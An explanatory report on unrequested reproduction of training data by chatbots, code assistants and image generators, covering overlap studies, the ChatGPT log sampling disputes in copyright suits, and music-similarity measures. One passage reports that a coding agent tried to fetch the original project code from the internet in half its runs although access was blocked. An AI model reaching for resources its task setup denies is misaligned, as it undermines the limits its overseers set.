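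"Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models" tested 11 chat models, released in 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, on 3,696 prompts for 15 writing tasks. Five tasks were creative, such as satire and travel blog posts; five were expository, meaning they explained or reported something; and five were argumentative, such as reviews and essays. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for most tasks themselves. They also took 1,000 from each of two Reddit forums, one where people post ideas for stories and one where they ask for simple explanations.

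Because the developers keep their training data secret, Aerni and colleagues searched ten terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. Their program handled each answer in four steps:

1. From each position in the answer, it found the longest run of text that also occurred in the web collection.
2. It subtracted the longest part of that run that also appeared in the prompt.
3. It marked every character inside a match that still had at least 50 characters after the subtraction.
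4. It divided the marked characters by the length of the answer to get the overlap rate.

The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Gemini's rate may be low partly because of a filter. Google's system sometimes returned a "recitation" error instead of an answer, and the researchers excluded missing answers.

The type of task affected overlap with existing text more than the choice of model did. Expository writing had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%. Half of the answers to the story ideas from Reddit had no match. Aerni and colleagues show a generated tutorial on changing a tire in which one step is almost word for word from one website and the next is from Bridgestone's. The matching sentences shared incidental wording, such as "you should be able to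 unscrew them mostly by hand", as well as instructions that can be phrased in only a few ways, such as removing the lug nuts.

Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, or roughly 17 words, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000 characters. The models produced around 50,000 answers, so the second figure is based on a handful. In one, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. In another, Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code from a tutorial on setting up a web server. The longest matches were often code, even though none of the tasks was about programming.

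The usual minimum of 50 tokens corresponds to 150–200 characters, so fewer than 2.5% of the answers would have met it. That percentage is more useful than the overlap rate to someone worried about publishing another writer's passage.

Aerni and colleagues also searched 72,839 answers from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of real chatbot conversations, and found similar overlap rates. They used only the first answer in each English conversation and skipped answers shorter than 500 characters. The answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The researchers didn't sort the conversations by what users requested, so the similar averages don't show that unrequested copying was equally common.

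### Comparing chatbots with people

To estimate how much overlap arises by coincidence, Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on human writing posted after the models' training data ended. They used 1,000 stories and 1,000 explanations from the two Reddit forums, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb.

The median overlap rate was zero for all three kinds of human writing, so at least half of the texts had no 50-character match. For the chat models, the median was as high as 7.5%.

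In the human-written film reviews, the median share of text matching the web was zero, but the average was over 7% because a few reviewers had copied almost everything. Of the 135 reviews in which at least 80% of the text matched, 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other websites. The longest human matches were therefore mostly deliberate plagiarism, which is a poor guide to how often people copy by accident.

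This comparison shows that people writing about the same subjects produce fewer matches than chatbots do, but the difference could arise simply because chatbots use more stock phrases. Claude 3 Haiku's "The sun was setting, casting long shadows across" matched text on the web, but so many stories contain a sentence like it that the model need not have memorized any particular one. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) likewise found fewer unique word sequences in creative writing by language models, and cautions that unusual wording is not the same as an original idea.

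### News before and after the training cutoff

In a second comparison, Aerni and colleagues asked the models for news stories about 20 real events from before their training data ended and 20 from afterwards. The stories about earlier events had almost twice the overlap rate. The same models wrote both sets in the same style, so conventional news language can't account for all of the overlap. It could account for about half, since that much remained in the stories about events too recent to be in the training data.

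Some of the other half may come from shared facts rather than memorized sentences. The web collection stops in March 2022, so it contains reports of the earlier events but not the later ones, and anyone who writes about the earlier events will repeat some of the names, dates and places in those reports. One of Gemini's matches is "which made landfall near Rockport on Friday, Aug", and a person describing the same hurricane might well have written that too. Stories written by people about both sets of events would have shown how much of the difference comes from shared facts.

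When writing news stories about known events, the models also sometimes repeated what a politician had said in an interview, and didn't always attribute it correctly. A user who asks for a news story probably expects real quotations, so repeating them is closer to requested reproduction than copying a paragraph of a reporter's own prose.

### Asking for original text

A user or developer might try to prevent copying by telling the model to be original. Aerni and colleagues tested this by telling the chatbot, before each prompt, that its main goal was to write something "completely original and free from any existing text on the Internet". For comparison, they tried a general instruction that doesn't mention originality, adapted from the one Anthropic uses for Claude. To save money, they left out the reviews and the Reddit prompts.

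The originality instruction reduced the average overlap rate from around 16% to around 6% for Meta's Llama models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. The general instruction reduced the rate slightly, but made no difference to matches longer than about 100 characters.

The originality instruction shortened the longest matches, but some answers still contained copied passages of 600 to 700 characters, or more than 100 words. These are the study's clearest cases of unrequested reproduction, because the instruction had explicitly ruled out existing text. Similarly, when psychologists offered people money to avoid copying, they copied less but did not stop. A model can perhaps avoid stock phrases by choosing less common words throughout, but to avoid a memorized passage, it would have to stop partway through a text in which nearly every next word is highly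 probable.

### What the overlap rates can and can't tell us

The 50-character minimum, about nine words, catches both stock phrases and distinctive ones. "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" is a cliché, while "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which GPT-4o wrote, appears on only a handful of web pages. Aerni and colleagues used a small language model to score samples of matching and non-matching text, and the matching text was more predictable on average. An overlap rate of 15% therefore doesn't mean that 15% of an answer is plagiarized.

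Searching the web instead of the real training data causes both undercounting and overcounting. The search misses anything the models learned from private sources or from web pages published after March 2022. It can also match a page that a model never trained on. Aerni and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound on reproduction, which is reasonable for long passages but less so for nine-word phrases that a model could have put together itself.

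The models are also two years old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study using chatbots from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer work is Barmina and colleagues' experiment with base models.

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) measured copying in a task where models filled a gap in a public text. Only 1,624 of about 1.28 million answers (0.13%) came close to the missing words, and the highest rate for any one model was 0.30%. Such copying was rare even though the surrounding text could have prompted a model to reproduce the original. But the researchers compared each answer only with the words missing from that gap, so they would have missed text copied from elsewhere.

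### Counting copies in code suggestions

Programming assistants were the first products whose copying anyone counted in everyday work. One of them, GitHub's Copilot, suggests code as a programmer types. In 2021, Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer at GitHub, examined 453,780 suggestions that Copilot had made to GitHub and Microsoft employees writing in Python. His report (GitHub, 2021) describes how he narrowed them down.

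A program searched for suggestions that shared at least 60 consecutive "words" with the training data, or roughly six average lines of code, counting every bracket and punctuation mark as a word. It flagged 473 suggestions, and 185 remained after Ziegler removed near-repeats. He then excluded 144 that were repetitive patterns, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or the obvious way to do something. That left 41 "recitations", about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a programmer used Copilot.

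All 41 passages occurred in at least ten files in the training data, and 35 occurred in more than a hundred. Copilot reproduced passages mostly at the start of a file, when the programmer had written little that was specific to the project. In one case it began an empty file with a standard software license that had appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data.

None of these programmers was trying to extract training data, and most of them probably wanted code for their own projects. But Ziegler counted text the programmer had already typed toward the length of a match, so if someone typed the first half of a well-known snippet and Copilot finished it, that could count as a recitation. Subtracting the typed text, as Aerni and colleagues did, might have reduced the total. The total also depends on Ziegler's judgment about what was too ordinary to count, although he published the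 matched passages so that others could sort them differently.

Two years later, GitHub (2023) reported that fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions matched public code. That is up to 100 times Ziegler's rate, but it doesn't show that copying had increased, because the new check compared stretches of only about 150 characters and nobody removed the trivial matches by hand. Again, matches were far more common in empty or nearly empty files.

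Whether the code already in a file makes copying more or less likely depends on whose code it is. The programmer's own code directs the model away from existing projects, while copied code leads it to copy more, much like the opening in a prefix attack. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025), GPT-4 wrote missing parts of Java programs, including some where the rest already matched an open-source project. The results suggest that programmers who accept some of a project's code early on may accumulate more of it without meaning to.

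Ordinary programming also produces many coincidental matches. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OLMo 3 completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word. A reference model, used to estimate how often this would happen without the same training, completed 1.2%. The researchers attributed the match to memorization for only about 0.5% of the functions. The other matches were predictable code or code that the reference model had encountered elsewhere.

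### Rebuilding whole programs

Current models write entire programs, and some copy far more than Copilot did. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave 13 recent models written specifications for 186 software projects. Each specification described what an existing public project did but left its internal design open. The models started with an empty folder and had no internet access, so they couldn't download the original.

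Ding and colleagues then measured what share of the 12-token sequences in each model's code also occurred in the original project.

| Model | Projects with over 50% overlap | Projects with over 75% overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 | 98.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 2 | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 1 | 91.9% |
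| Eight other models | 0 | 0 | 33.3% |

Twelve tokens is only about one line of code, so a single match means little. But the eight models in the last row worked from the same specifications, and no more than a third of any model's code matched the original. The specifications therefore can't have dictated the wording, and an overlap of more than 90% is almost certainly memorization.

Copying wasn't necessary for success. Fable 5 passed the tests about as often on the projects it had largely copied as on the others, while Opus 5's pass rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on the largely copied ones.

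Fable 5 copied more than half of its code in 16% of the projects, but we can't use this as a rate for ordinary programming. The median specification was about 16,900 characters long, and each described the behavior of a real project so closely that a model could recognize it. Programmers who describe a program that doesn't exist yet give the model less to recognize. The copies were still unrequested in the sense that the user in these tests asked for a new implementation.

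The table also shows that results from older models may not apply to newer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 copied most of its code in 24 projects, while Opus 4.6, one of the eight models in the last row, did so in none. Ding and colleagues ran this test only once per model, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A programming assistant with internet access can also look for the original code online. Both *E2E-SWE* and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), which used tasks from public C and C++ projects, prevented this. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to fetch the project's original code in half of its runs in the second paper, while the other models did so in at most 3.5% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had copied very little in *E2E-SWE*, with a highest overlap of 14%. With a working connection, it might have copied code it retrieved without being asked to, and a test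 of memorization would miss those copies.

### Image generators and their captions

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, so researchers can test them with captions from the training data. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which the researchers gave 9,000 such captions to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then searched 12 million of its training images for objects or backgrounds that also appeared in the new pictures. About 170 of the new pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5 for similarity, the level above which the researchers saw a lot of copying.

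Although prompting with a training caption resembles a prefix attack, none of the 9,000 pictures matched the image that its caption came from. The copies came from other training images, and certain phrases seemed to trigger them. For example, when a prompt contained "Canvas Wall Art Print", the same unrequested sofa from the training data appeared about 20% of the time, whatever wall art the prompt described.

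Other captions asked for something that already existed. One named Van Gogh's painting of a café terrace, and the model reproduced it. So the 1.88% includes both requested and unrequested copies. The researchers point out that training captions may contain more of these trigger phrases than other prompts do, which would raise the rate. But they searched less than 0.6% of the training images, so they must have missed some copies.

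Somepalli, Singla and colleagues then tested prompts written by real users. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), they ran 100,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection, through Stable Diffusion 2.1. This time they searched about 400 million images, roughly 40% of the dataset. About 1,200 of the generated images (1.2%) scored above 0.5.

We can't attribute the lower rate to the change in prompts, because the researchers also changed the model and searched many more images. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on data with many duplicates removed, which should also reduce copying. Some of the 1,200 matches were false alarms, in which the two images shared only a simple texture.

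These prompts came from ordinary use, but some still requested the material that was reproduced. One asked for the actor Jake Gyllenhaal, whose face a user would expect to look familiar. Another asked for a "flower made of fire" on a black background and produced a near-copy of an artist's picture of orchids. Only the second copy was clearly unrequested. The rate of unrequested copying in this experiment must be lower than the rate of all copying, but the researchers didn't count the two kinds separately, so the difference is unknown.

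Somepalli and colleagues also found that image models often copied little without a text prompt, whereas unprompted language models copied a great deal. In their training experiments, a specific caption could lead a model to reproduce the image it was paired with. Repeating an image in the training data with the same caption increased copying, but varying the caption each time largely prevented the increase.

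### Innocent prompts that researchers searched for

Online shops that print designs on demand create nearly ideal conditions for this kind of memorization, because they paste thousands of designs onto one photograph of a person in a T-shirt. The training data then contains thousands of pictures that are identical except for the design and whose captions share a product name. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, collected 108 product names from such websites and combined them with plain descriptions such as "blue", "floral" or "abstract art".

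Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced at least part of a product photograph when prompted with 43 of the 108 product names. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face. Newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney 6.1, also reproduced images from the same prompts, but less often and less exactly. Seventy volunteers compared generated pictures with possible sources, and their judgments supported the researchers' own.

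These prompts contain less of a request than any others used with image models. Someone who types "blue Unisex T-Shirt" has not named or hinted at a person, a photograph or a character, whereas a user who gets Mario from "video game" and "plumber" has at least hinted at him. The T-shirt user would reasonably assume that the model had invented the face. But Yarkoni and colleagues chose product names that they expected to cause copying, so 43 out of 108 isn't the rate for ordinary prompts. A user could still type one of those names without requesting a copy.

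To see whether people write such prompts, Yarkoni and colleagues searched two collections of prompts from everyday use. The product names appeared in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts, or about 0.18%, and in 818 of 1.8 million from DiffusionDB. The original pictures were not available, so the researchers generated new ones from 35 of the shortest prompts. Fifteen of these prompts led to copies, including 8 of the 20 from Midjourney. If the other Midjourney prompts with these product names led to copies at the same rate, about 0.07% of all the Midjourney prompts would do so. That estimate is probably too high for these names, since longer prompts give the model more detail to follow, but it leaves out every other phrase that might have the same effect.

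## How often was copied text found in real ChatGPT conversations?

Aerni and colleagues searched 72,839 chatbot answers from public collections. Copyright lawsuits against OpenAI have since led to a search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. A judicial panel combined many of these suits in 2025, including those brought by the *New York Times* and the novelists John Grisham and George R. R. Martin, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Experts on both sides searched only for the plaintiffs' articles and books, so their counts exclude copies of other text.

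The news publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers agreed. But in October 2025, according to the National Law Review, OpenAI proposed to run keyword searches itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI the following month to produce all 20 million, anonymized. The full set is more useful for measuring copying because researchers can look for copies that a keyword search would miss.

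### The parties' counts

All the table's figures come from two briefs OpenAI filed on September 4, 2026. The news figures are from OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), and the book figures are from the brief OpenAI (2026) filed against the authors.

| Whose expert searched | Works | Copies found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News | 24 in 20 million | 0.00012% |
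| *New York Times* and Daily News group | News | Not given | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | News | Not given | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | News | Not given | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept | News | Not given | 0.000002% |
| OpenAI | Books | 14 in 20 million | 0.00007% |
| Authors | Books | 31 in 108 million | 0.00003% |

These rates come from different searches. The Intercept's rate would mean less than half a copy in 20 million conversations, so its expert must have searched a larger set. The smaller publishers' rates may also be low because their experts had fewer articles to look for.

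The copied passages were short. OpenAI reports that the longest news passages were 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 book passages, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. Most of the book passages are therefore shorter than the 50 tokens, or about 37 words, usually required as evidence of memorization. Some of them may be well-known quotations that the model could have learned from many places.

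OpenAI also says that none of the 14 passages made up more than 0.017% of a book. For the 122-word passage to stay within that limit, the book would need more than 700,000 words, over twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

### What 24 cases can establish

The random sample of 20 million conversations contained 24 copies, but another sample of the same size would probably contain a different number. If copies occur independently of one another, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 15 to 36 copies per 20 million conversations, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million.

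The estimate is about 1,200 copies per billion conversations, with an interval of 800 to 1,800. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI had preserved tens of billions of conversations. At the same rate, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copies of these publishers' articles.

The publishers first requested 120 million conversations, which would have given a more precise estimate. At the same rate, they would have contained about 144 copies, and the interval would have narrowed to between 1.0 and 1.4 per million. But a larger sample would not have corrected any bias in how OpenAI stored or selected the conversations.

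The count is also a poor guide to copying from other sources. Aerni and colleagues found matches of at least 1,000 characters in about 100 per million chatbot answers. That is far more than 1.2 per million, even though their matches had to be much longer. They looked for any web text, mostly in answers to writing tasks, whereas OpenAI's expert looked for particular publishers' articles in conversations on all topics.

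Many of those articles were also unlikely to come up in conversations. Over 95% of the *Times* articles in the case predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds predate 1981. The works in the news cases include sports results from July 13, 1941, and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics.

### Which conversations to count

Most conversations are about subjects such as recipes or software, which offer little opportunity to copy a news article. In a November letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) disputes the publishers' claim that 14% to 24% of conversations are relevant. The publishers took those percentages from a study that classified that share of ChatGPT use as "seeking information". OpenAI objects that this category includes questions about how to poach an egg. The table therefore divides the same 24 copies by several possible totals.

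| What is counted | Number in the sample | Copies per million |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ChatGPT outputs | 95 million | 0.25 |
| All conversations | 20 million | 1.2 |
| Conversations seeking information, at 24% | 4.8 million | 5 |
| Conversations seeking information, at 14% | 2.8 million | 8.6 |
| Conversations about events in the articles, if these were 1% | 200,000 | 120 |

The last row uses an invented figure, 1%, to show the size of the effect. If that figure is right and all the copies came from those conversations, about one in 8,300 of them contained a copy. That is 100 times the overall rate, because the same number of copies is divided among 1% of the conversations.

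Calculating a rate of unrequested copying would require the number of requests for new writing, which none of these totals provides. That number could include requests to summarize a news event, but would exclude questions about a museum's opening hours.

### Had the users asked for the text?

Neither side appears to have published a breakdown of the 24 copies by whether the user had asked for the text.

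OpenAI's expert examined all 68 alleged copies in the parties' opening expert reports, which covered 108 million conversations. He concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the copies. OpenAI cites this result to dispute the publishers' claim that it concealed copying by removing details such as bylines from articles before training.

Knowing the source of a text is different from asking for it. A user who pastes in the start of a *Times* article and asks for the rest does both. A user who asks for a new essay and gets a sentence credited to the *Times* knows the source but didn't ask for the sentence. A user can also ask for a text without knowing its source, for example by pasting in an unsigned paragraph and asking what comes next.

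The five copies whose source wasn't obvious are the most likely to have misled users. Five in 108 million is about 46 per billion, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 108. We can't treat this as the rate of unrequested copying, because some of the five users may have asked for the text and some of the other 63 may not have.

OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. This should reduce requested copies more than unrequested ones, since a user who asks for a new essay isn't requesting copyrighted text. Unrequested copies may therefore make up a larger share of all copies in the logs than they would without that training.

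### The parties' experiments on the same works

Both sides also ran their own prompts through the models. OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen news articles, and none of the more than 68,000 outputs contained copied text. This result does not rule out a true rate as high as about 44 copies per million outputs. At the rate found in the real conversations, an experiment of this size would be expected to produce only 0.08 copies.

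The expert then tried to force copying from 19 articles, one from each outlet. With more than 9,400 prompts, he recovered an average of 2.3% of their text.

Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts. According to OpenAI, they worked with non-public models and special settings, and their prompts contained titles, authors' names or parts of the articles. The models reproduced parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works, and on average less than 4.4% of each, which is fewer than 22 words of a 500-word article.

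The percentages are small, but they may represent many articles. PPC Land reports that the news plaintiffs are suing over more than 10.8 million works. If the models partly reproduced close to 2.6% of them, that could amount to more than 200,000 articles.

The authors' expert submitted over 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which gave the model a passage from a book and told it to continue word for word. The longest continuous copy was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, more than 15 times as long as the longest book passage in the real conversations. Like the *Times*'s exhibit of copied articles, these prompts tested whether the model could copy text, not how likely it was to do so in ordinary use.

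### What is wrong with the sample

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations, arguing that it doesn't represent ordinary use (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Their objections affect the estimate in different ways.

The publishers say that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, including some after Judge Wang's May 2025 order to preserve them, and that it made tens of billions of others unsearchable by compressing them. Users had erased many of the deleted conversations or held them in a temporary mode. If people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles were more likely to erase their conversations, the sample would contain too few requested copies. It's harder to see why users would systematically erase unrequested copies that they hadn't noticed.

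The publishers say OpenAI replaced about 10% of the chosen conversations with others. They attribute over a million replacements to continued deletion and 731,402 to what OpenAI called a processing error. The replacements probably had a limited effect on the count. If the missing tenth had contained copies ten times as often as the rest, the original sample's rate would have been about 1.9 times the rate in the conversations that remained.

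The publishers also say the sample has too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. This matters a great deal to their claim that ChatGPT copies current articles from the web, but much less for memorized text, because the missing copies would come from fetched pages.

In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, which Judge Wang said made it "unusable". OpenAI had called the redactions "intentionally robust" and said they protected users' privacy. It supplied a less redacted version in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hides some of their names and web domains. A redacted name in the middle of a copied sentence splits one match into two shorter ones, so the remaining redactions could have hidden some copies and made others look shorter.

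More broadly, the publishers complain that sampling may have been unnecessary. In May 2025 an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, told the court that the company had no system for searching large numbers of conversations for particular content. The publishers say he revealed in his second deposition, in April 2026, that OpenAI had already built such tools. If OpenAI had run these tools on each month's conversations before deleting or compressing them, it could have counted copies in far more than 20 million conversations.

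### Conversations from before the filter

The count may also be low because OpenAI had begun to filter ChatGPT's answers for copied text. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million conversation logs from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing these logs with later ones could show how many copies the models produced before the filter started removing them.

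OpenAI had opposed the request. It told the court that the logs were "non-representative, incomplete" and that the 20 million conversations already represented the same pool of data. The 88 million conversations come from two collections. In May 2026 OpenAI said that the plaintiffs had been able to inspect the larger one, with 78 million conversations, since April 2025.

The authors' expert found 31 copies of book text in 108 million conversations, probably the 88 million older ones and the 20 million in the sample. Even if all 31 came from the older logs, the rate there would be about 0.35 per million, half the 0.7 that OpenAI's expert found in the sample. This rough comparison gives no sign that copying from books was much more common before the filter. But the two experts may have defined a copy differently, and OpenAI doesn't regard the older logs as representative.

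One advantage of the older logs for studying memorization is that, according to their publishers, they contain no conversations with web retrieval. A copied passage in them therefore can't have come from a page that ChatGPT had just fetched, but it could have come from text that the user pasted in.

The Class Plaintiffs (2026), who are authors and the Authors Guild, also assert in their own motion that the models reproduce their books to users. Almost all the supporting evidence is redacted in the public version. For now, the news publishers are pressing their claims about copied outputs only against Microsoft. PPC Land reports that the publishers don't consider the claims against OpenAI ready for a decision until the court rules on their request for sanctions.

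PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated its count of 24 in a brief on October 23, 2026, and that the court had not yet ruled on the motion. The publishers have also asked for a finding that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. If the judge grants this as a penalty for withholding evidence, the jury will have to accept the finding, but it won't measure how often ChatGPT copies.

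### How large a sample a rare event requires

A similar dispute arose when Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. In March 2025 Magistrate Judge Van Keulen (2025) ordered Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample of Claude's records from before and after the lawsuit began. The order required the company to keep each output together with its prompt, which is necessary for telling requested lyrics from unrequested ones.

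The parties couldn't agree on the sample's size. In the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), the publishers wanted 24.5 million records and Anthropic proposed 1 million. The publishers accepted Anthropic's assumption that 0.006% of records would be relevant, and wanted to estimate that share to within 5% of its value, with 95% confidence. The calculation has two steps:

1. The margin of error for a rare event is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of cases. A 5% margin therefore requires (1.96 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,540 cases.
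2. At a rate of 0.006%, finding that many cases takes about 1,540 ÷ 0.00006, or 25.6 million records. The publishers' figure is slightly lower, perhaps because they adjusted for the limited number of records that existed.

The court's May 2025 order in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* required 5 million prompt-and-output pairs, a number between the two proposals.

| Sample size | Expected cases at 0.006% | Margin of error |
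|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Anthropic) | 60 | ±25% |
| 5 million (court) | 300 | ±11% |
| 24.5 million (publishers) | 1,470 | ±5% |

These margins depend on a rate that the parties assumed before anyone examined the sample. According to OpenAI's letter, the news publishers' expert similarly expected 0.001% to 0.006% of the ChatGPT conversations to contain relevant outputs, or 200 to 1,200 in 20 million. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies, although "relevant" may cover more than verbatim copying. With 24 cases, the margin is about ±40%. Estimating a rate that low to within 5% would take about 1.3 billion conversations.

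Any count from real logs can include the plaintiffs' own tests, a problem the judge in the Concord case also addressed. The music publishers and their agents had prompted Claude for lyrics while investigating it. In November 2025 the judge ordered them to disclose how many of an earlier set of 15,000 records came from their own prompts, and how many of those prompts had produced lyrics and how many had failed, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic that it should be allowed* (2025). A month later, the site reported that the publishers also had to disclose the number of their prompts in the 5-million-record sample.

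The ChatGPT logs could contain similar tests by lawyers, journalists or researchers. If six of the 24 copies came from such tests, the rate for ordinary users would be a quarter lower.

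## How is copying judged in music, where little is identical?

The searches of ChatGPT logs looked for identical words, but a search for identical sounds would miss most copying in music. Two versions of a song can differ in key, tempo, voice and accompaniment, and listeners will still recognize the same song. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and courts were doing this long before software could generate music.

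### George Harrison and "He's So Fine"

"He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, uses two short phrases. In sol-fa, which names notes by their place in the scale, the first is sol-mi-re and the second sol-la-do-la-do. According to Casebriefs' *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, neither phrase was new, but four repetitions of the first followed by four of the second made a highly unusual pattern. "My Sweet Lord", which the former Beatle George Harrison released in 1970, also repeats the first phrase four times, then moves to the second. One repetition of the second phrase in "He's So Fine" has an extra note, sol-la-do-la-re-do, and a version of Harrison's song had the same extra note in the same place.

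The older song's owner sued, and in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), Judge Richard Owen concluded that Harrison had copied it subconsciously. Nobody can observe subconscious copying, so the court had to infer it from two other facts. A later appeal opinion, *ABKCO Music v. Harrisongs Music*, lists them as substantial similarity between the songs and Harrison's access to the earlier one.

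The evidence of access came largely from the charts. "He's So Fine" reached number one in the United States, and when it was number 12 in England, a Beatles song was number one, as Kamerzel notes in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music*. Unlike a psychologist running an experiment on cryptomnesia, Owen had to infer what Harrison had heard, but the inference was safe because Harrison was a professional musician and the song was so popular.

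Access and similarity can make coincidence unlikely, but they can't distinguish subconscious from deliberate copying, since both would leave the same evidence. Owen accepted that Harrison hadn't copied on purpose, but Musicologize's *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* notes that Owen still held him liable.

A commentary by GW Law disputes the court's statement that the harmonies were identical. Harrison used simple three-note chords where "He's So Fine" has four-note seventh chords, and his second phrase alternates between two chords where the original stays on one. Harrison also didn't write the score that the court analyzed, because he couldn't write musical notation. Any score leaves out some of what a listener hears, so the person who writes it down partly decides what counts as similar.

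### Comparing two melodies note by note

A singer who starts "He's So Fine" on a higher note changes every pitch in it but not the tune. A program that compares melodies therefore has to ignore the key. It can do this by recording only the intervals between successive notes, measured in semitones (the smallest step on a piano). The phrase sol-mi-re goes down three semitones and then two in every key. Alternatively, the program can record each note's place in the scale, as sol-fa does.

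The program then lines up the two melodies, leaving gaps where one has a note that the other lacks. Biologists use the same technique to compare DNA. In 2018 Patrick Savage and colleagues applied a score of this kind, percent melodic identity, to copyright cases:

percent melodic identity = identical aligned notes ÷ mean length of the two melodies

The two forms of the second phrase in "He's So Fine" make a short example:

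| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain phrase | sol | la | do | la | (gap) | do |
| With the extra note | sol | la | do | la | re | do |

Five notes match. The phrases have five and six notes, a mean of 5.5, so the score is 5 ÷ 5.5, or 91%.

Comparing intervals instead gives a much lower score. The plain phrase becomes +2, +3, −3, +3, and the other becomes +2, +3, −3, +5, −2. The extra note replaces the final +3 with +5 and −2, so three intervals match. The mean length is 4.5, which gives a score of 67%. We can't compare percentages from two studies unless the melodies were written down in the same way.

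Even unrelated phrases can score above zero. The first and second phrases of "He's So Fine" have one matching note, sol, and a mean length of four notes, so they score 25%. As with text, we need to know how unrelated material scores before we can interpret a score.

Neither version of the calculation accounts for rhythm. The carol "Joy to the World" opens with a plain descending scale, and only the rhythm makes it recognizable. Percent melodic identity would score those eight notes as identical to a descending scale in a beginner's piano exercise.

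### Giving rare patterns more weight

Defendants in music cases often argue that all pop songs share material. The argument has some merit, since most melodies move by small steps within the same few scales. Daniel Müllensiefen and Marc Pendzich (2009) studied how well modern measures of melodic similarity could predict court decisions. To account for material that many songs share, they gave less weight to common patterns.

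Their weighted measure cuts each melody into short overlapping patterns of a few notes and looks up how many songs in a large pop collection contain each pattern. A pattern's weight is the logarithm of the total number of songs divided by the number that contain it. In its simplest form, the score is:

similarity = weight of shared patterns ÷ (weight of shared patterns + weight of patterns found in only one melody)

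Suppose the collection has 10,000 songs. With base-2 logarithms, a pattern that occurs in 5,000 of them has a weight of 1, and one that occurs in 10 has a weight of about 10. Now suppose two melodies have four patterns each and share two of them.

| | Shared patterns | Unshared patterns | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common material shared | 2 common (weight 2) | 4 rare (weight 40) | 2 ÷ 42 = 5% |
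| Rare material shared | 2 rare (weight 20) | 4 common (weight 4) | 20 ÷ 24 = 83% |

A plain count would give 2 ÷ 6, or 33%, in both cases. The objection that pop songs share material mostly doesn't apply to the weighted score, because shared clichés add almost nothing to it.

A program that gives more weight to rare patterns of notes wouldn't necessarily have detected the copying in "My Sweet Lord". The court found the arrangement of the two musical phrases unusual, but neither phrase was rare. If the program looked only at patterns of a few notes, it would give each phrase a low weight and never examine the sequence of eight or so phrases.

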